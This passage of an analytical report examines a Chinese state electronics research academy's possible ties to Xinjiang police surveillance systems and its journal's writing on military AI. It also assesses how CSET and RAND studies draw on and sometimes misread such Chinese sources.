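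Wu, the academy's most visible connection with this work, told reporters in December 2015 that predicting terrorist acts was more important than examining their causes afterwards. According to Oster and Zhai, the software would cross-reference bank accounts, jobs, hobbies, purchases and camera footage. It might flag a poor villager who suddenly had a lot of money, or someone with no relatives abroad who often phoned foreigners. CETC had won the contract in October 2014, and another of its executives said the first trials would take place in Xinjiang and Tibet.

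The IJOP probably grew out of that contract, since the builder, region and purpose all match. It is much less certain whether the academy worked on it. Wu spoke as chief engineer of the whole group, and being on the academy's list of distinguished engineers does not show which institute did the work. The academy advertised for public security specialists in 2016, so it was at least active in the field or planning to be, but the recruitment notice does not tie those posts to Xinjiang.

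A laboratory in Urumqi might provide a firmer connection. A national engineering laboratory for using big data to detect and prevent risks to "social security", meaning public order, opened there on 21 July 2017. China's planning agency had approved CETC to build it that January, according to China Daily's *National engineering laboratory opens in UHDZ* (2017), and Wu spoke at the opening. CETC's partners were a special investigation unit of the Xinjiang police and big-data researchers from the Ministry of Public Security. The deputy chief of Xinjiang's police co-chaired the panel that selected the laboratory's first 16 grant recipients. Human Rights Watch inferred from the research topics that the police wanted to use data from phones and checkpoints to study whom people met and where they went, and to predict what they would do. That would go well beyond the simple rules in the app.

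It is unclear whether the academy hosts this laboratory. China Daily and Human Rights Watch say that CETC founded it but not which institute runs it. The planning agency's approval document, or the affiliations listed in papers by the laboratory's researchers, could show which one does.

CETC has another national big-data laboratory, in the south-western province of Guizhou, which is easy to confuse with the one in Urumqi. It works on government administration and was approved on 23 November 2016. Its main builder was CETC's Big Data Research Institute, a company that CETC set up with the province and its capital, Guiyang. The Guizhou laboratory's arrangements therefore don't show who runs the one in Urumqi.

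The detailed evidence on the IJOP and the Urumqi laboratory dates from 2016 to 2019, so their condition in 2025 and 2026 is uncertain. The police may since have replaced the app's simple rules with machine learning, or moved the data to another system. In May 2021, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism approved a laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China to develop AI for supervising online music, games and performances. Wu chaired the laboratory's academic committee before the engineering academy removed Wu from its roster.

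## What the academy publishes on military AI and how Western analysts use it

The academy publishes a technical journal, the *Journal of China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology* (中国电子科学研究院学报). Its articles are dated and usually list the authors' employers, so they are easier to attribute than CETC's press releases. But many of the authors work elsewhere. Four articles from 2024 on military AI and information networks have 14 authors in total, only four of whom were at the academy.

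### What the journal's authors want from AI

Academy staff alone wrote one of the four articles, *Development Vision for Future Intelligent Network Information System* (Ma, Qian and Wang, 2024), which outlines the network that should connect Chinese forces in a future war. They argue that the sudden growth of AI is changing the technology of combat and that the network has to change with it, and they describe what the new network should be able to do and how to structure it. They advise planners to strengthen top-level design, plan research further ahead and find new ways to manage development. The academy does top-level design itself, so its staff have an interest in recommending more of it. At seven pages with six references, the article reads as a statement of direction.

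Engineers elsewhere in CETC take a similar view. In *Study on the Development of Networking Information System of Systems*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2024) expect battlefield boundaries to blur, uncrewed forces to grow and whole systems of systems to compete with each other. They want to make the network as a whole more intelligent, which they call "system intelligence", and to build up a "digital space" alongside it. Zuo worked at the 28th Institute and the three co-authors at CETC's development planning institute. That institute shares the academy's Beijing postcode, 100041, but its Chinese name identifies it as a separate limited company.

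*The Preliminary Study on Intelligence Development of Airborne ISR Equipment* (Shen and Zhen, 2024) reviews how Chinese and foreign forces have used AI in intelligence-gathering aircraft to detect and identify targets and to manage sensors. For Chinese aircraft, Shen and Zhen call for better perception, easier interaction between people and machines, and better management of the radio spectrum, which radars and radios have to share. They also call for demonstrations to test the technology. Zhen worked at the academy and Shen at Lingyun Science and Technology Group, a company in Wuhan.

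*Research on the Business Framework of the New Generation of Electronic Target* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to daily military work. Four of its five authors worked at CETC's 29th Institute in Chengdu, and the fifth belonged to PLA Unit 31307 in the same city. The paper covers intelligence on electronic targets, such as radars. An analyst might have to produce one reliable entry from an intercepted signal, an old report and a photograph that point to different radars at the same base. Li, Liu and colleagues identify three obstacles: a growing load of text, huge volumes of data that contain little of value, and weak analysis of how targets work together as a system. They propose using large AI models and big-data methods, and include some examples from engineering practice.

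Some of the software in the journal is more modest. One system in the 2024 volume uses WPS, a Chinese office package, to fill in intelligence reports from templates. Where the papers specify a use for AI, it is to find, identify and sort information before it reaches a commander. None of the four abstracts mentions letting software decide when to fire.

Li Boxia and three co-authors described a more basic obstacle in the journal in March 2022. According to the account of their article in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study (Bresnick 2024), China lacks combat data for training intelligent weapons because it has not fought a war for more than four decades. Exercises are smaller and less intense than battle, and simulations take time and money. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because of the confusion and because the enemy would try to deceive. Bresnick also cites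 the article, among others, for the complaint that sensors and weapons produce too much varied data to process in real time. Both problems can exist at once, since an early-warning aircraft can record millions of radar echoes on peacetime patrols without recording one from an enemy attack. Li Boxia's group therefore recommended methods that need less labelled data.

### Reports on American military technology

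The journal also reviews foreign military technology, including that of the United States. In 2020 Chen Caihui and Xian Shanshan analysed Joint All-Domain Operations, the US military's plan for land, sea, air, space and cyber forces to act together. In 2021 Pan Qi and Ma Zhiqiang reviewed mosaic warfare, an American idea for building a force from many small units that commanders can recombine like tiles. In October 2021 Xie Jing and Zhang Ruijian covered US advances in networks and information technology and their military uses.

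Chinese researchers use these reviews in their own work. *Digital twin battlefield* (Xiong and Li, 2025), an article about a virtual battlefield updated with real-time data, cites Pan and Ma's review. Ma Zhiqiang is probably also the lead author of the academy's 2024 plan for an intelligent network. If so, Ma studied an American model before sketching a Chinese one. The reviews are therefore useful evidence of what Chinese designers read, but they don't show that the PLA has, or even wants, the capabilities they describe.

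A WeChat account called 学术plus also publishes digests of foreign defence technology. The account may belong to the journal, and its WeChat registration details would show whether it does.

### AI security and the word 安全

The academy has published little on AI security, risk or governance, and CAICT's white papers on the subject are not its work.

The Chinese term 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". A classifier that mistakes an airliner for a bomber has a safety problem if bad weather caused the error, and a security problem if an enemy caused it by tampering with the training data. Bresnick chose between the English words based on context, so another translator could reasonably choose the other word in some passages, which would change their subject.

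Bresnick's survey includes two articles from the academy's journal, the one by Li Boxia's group and the one by Xie and Zhang. Both deal partly with security, and Bresnick cites them, along with two articles from other publications, for ways to protect AI systems from intrusion. The proposals include software that looks for vulnerabilities, networks that keep working after damage, and "zero trust", under which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Li Boxia's group also worries about unrealistic training data, which is closer to a safety problem because a poorly trained weapon can fail without enemy interference.

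Other authors in the survey cover more of the risks that English readers associate with AI safety. Zhang Guyue, writing on the laws of war, feared that people might not be able to control AI systems fully. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang assessed arms control for lethal autonomous weapons and pointed out that nobody can test such a weapon in every situation it might face. Chen Xi and two co-authors warned that an adversary could contaminate training data. None of these three articles appeared in the academy's journal.

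### Western surveys of Chinese writing

Bresnick notes that the PLA has not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, so foreign analysts rely heavily on articles and speeches. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, told a US congressional commission in 2019 about the uses of AI that the PLA was reportedly developing, from remote sensing to jam-resistant communications. Kania (2025) later traced the history of Chinese command systems and the fibre-optic cables, satellites and short-wave links that support them. In this account, Chinese leaders kept emphasizing command systems partly because they saw information technology advancing abroad. The history draws on sources ranging from People's Daily to Western studies of nuclear command.

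In 2021 Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of CNA, an American research organisation, published a preliminary analysis of the PLA and intelligent warfare. Bresnick cites it for the finding that Chinese strategists expect AI to speed up operations and help with detection, targeting and strikes. In 2023 the European Leadership Network compiled an annotated bibliography of Chinese writing on military AI, including its use in nuclear command. Other researchers can use the bibliography to go back to the texts.

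Bresnick wanted to know what Chinese experts saw as their own side's weaknesses. The study began with a search of a large Chinese journal database for titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022 that contained pairs of terms such as "weapon" and "artificial intelligence". Bresnick read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics at other universities 12. The other 11 were by writers with different affiliations or none listed.

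Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. They worried about untrustworthy AI, scarce data, vulnerable networks, poor sensors, and a lack of standards and testing. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data existed only on paper. The sample ends in December 2022, so it cannot reflect the interest in large models that Li and colleagues showed in 2024.

The academy's share of this evidence is small. Only two of the 59 articles come from its journal, and the academy accounts for four of the author affiliations. Bresnick's list of the most frequent affiliations probably counts authors rather than articles, because the five defence-industry institutes on it total 23, while the whole industry produced only 16 articles. The academy's four authors could therefore all have worked on a single article. A CETC data-link laboratory, listed separately from the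 academy, accounts for another five affiliations.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals, along with officers' statements and press reports. Its main finding is that the PLA wants to build AI into its kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Logistics was another frequent subject. The Chinese authors also admitted that data is scarce, algorithms are inadequate, commanders understand too little about AI, and the technology creates new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The academy belongs to a state company, so its journal may well fall outside a sample of PLA publications.

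The CSET and RAND studies differ on how much attention Chinese writers pay to the dangers of military AI. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. Opinion may have changed after 2022, but the difference in samples is a simpler explanation. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which favour articles about these dangers, and several of the articles appeared in journals of law or international relations. RAND's sample came from the PLA's own publications. PLA authors sometimes raise the issue elsewhere, as Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun did in the journal *Foreign Affairs Review* in 2022.

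### From the academy's journal to a CSET report

Bresnick's use of Xie and Zhang's 2021 article illustrates how a Western survey can change the meaning of a Chinese text. The article's Chinese title, 美军网信前沿重点领域科技创新与军事应用研究, identifies its subject as the US military (美军). Bresnick cites it in a chapter on Chinese experts' views of AI-enabled warfare, for the claim that 5G will ensure "seamless networking among unmanned systems". The main text presents this as something Chinese experts argue, and the United States appears only in the endnote, in the article's title.

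The quoted words could be Xie and Zhang's own forecast for all advanced forces or their summary of American plans. If they are a summary, they are evidence of what Xie and Zhang had read about the Pentagon, but not much evidence of what the two expected from the PLA. The surrounding passage in the Chinese article would show which reading is right.

Li Boxia's article is better evidence. Its title, 人工智能技术在军事领域的应用思考, means roughly "thoughts on the application of AI technology in the military field". The remark about four decades without a war can only be about China, and Li's is the only article Bresnick cites for it.

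The problem extends beyond the academy's journal. Bresnick's table lists 20 concerns about trustworthy AI. For seven of them, the notes cite at least one article with American forces or policy in its title, and for two of the seven, such an article is the only source. Five of the seven cite the same article, by Zeng Zilin, on the US military's measures and challenges in adopting AI. The concerns can still apply to China, since neural networks are equally hard to explain in both countries, but this sourcing makes them weaker evidence of trouble with any particular PLA system.

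### How far analysts can rely on open texts

Bresnick acknowledges the borrowing and lists coverage of foreign militaries, mostly the U.S. military, as one of seven kinds of article in the sample. A reviewer of the study also noted that Chinese analysts rarely discuss cyberattacks escalating into armed conflict, so one author who did may have been repeating an American argument.

Secrecy and censorship also limit what analysts can learn from these publications. Authors who know about secret work cannot describe it, many others do not know about it, and the state can remove whole publications. Two of the 2024 abstracts may show traces of editing. The English abstract by Ma and colleagues mentions "our army's" advantage and threats to "our country", but the Chinese version contains neither phrase. The English abstract by Shen and Zhen lists both communications and command and control among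 the fields where AI has advanced, while the Chinese version names only detection, identification and sensor management. Someone may have toned down the Chinese text after it was translated, though a loose translation could also explain the differences.

Authors may also stand to gain from what they recommend. Bresnick treats recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA, because open criticism could damage an author's career. This reading is plausible for a naval officer who asks for better data, but less convincing for the vice-chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who called Chinese sensors inferior and asked for state funding, or for academy staff who ask for more top-level design.

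Bresnick defends the method by arguing that people writing for other Chinese experts are unlikely to misrepresent technology deliberately, but does not claim that they influence the PLA. A large sample also reduces the weight of any one eccentric author. It helps less with errors that authors share, because ten articles based on the same Pentagon document are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

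Wang and colleagues were more concerned about the gap between academic writing and military practice, so they also looked at news reports of AI in use. They found that PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published one or two articles a month on AI in kill chains, some written by people in operational units. These articles are good evidence of what the PLA wants its officers to think about, but weaker evidence that it has working systems, because official media have reasons to report success.

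Contract notices are a more independent check, because they record what the PLA was prepared to pay for. The 28th Institute's big-data contract, cited in the study by McFaul and colleagues, supports the complaints about data. It suggests that the PLA took the problem seriously, though not that the system solved it. The intelligent network that Ma and colleagues propose would be harder to check this way, because the PLA would probably keep such contracts secret.
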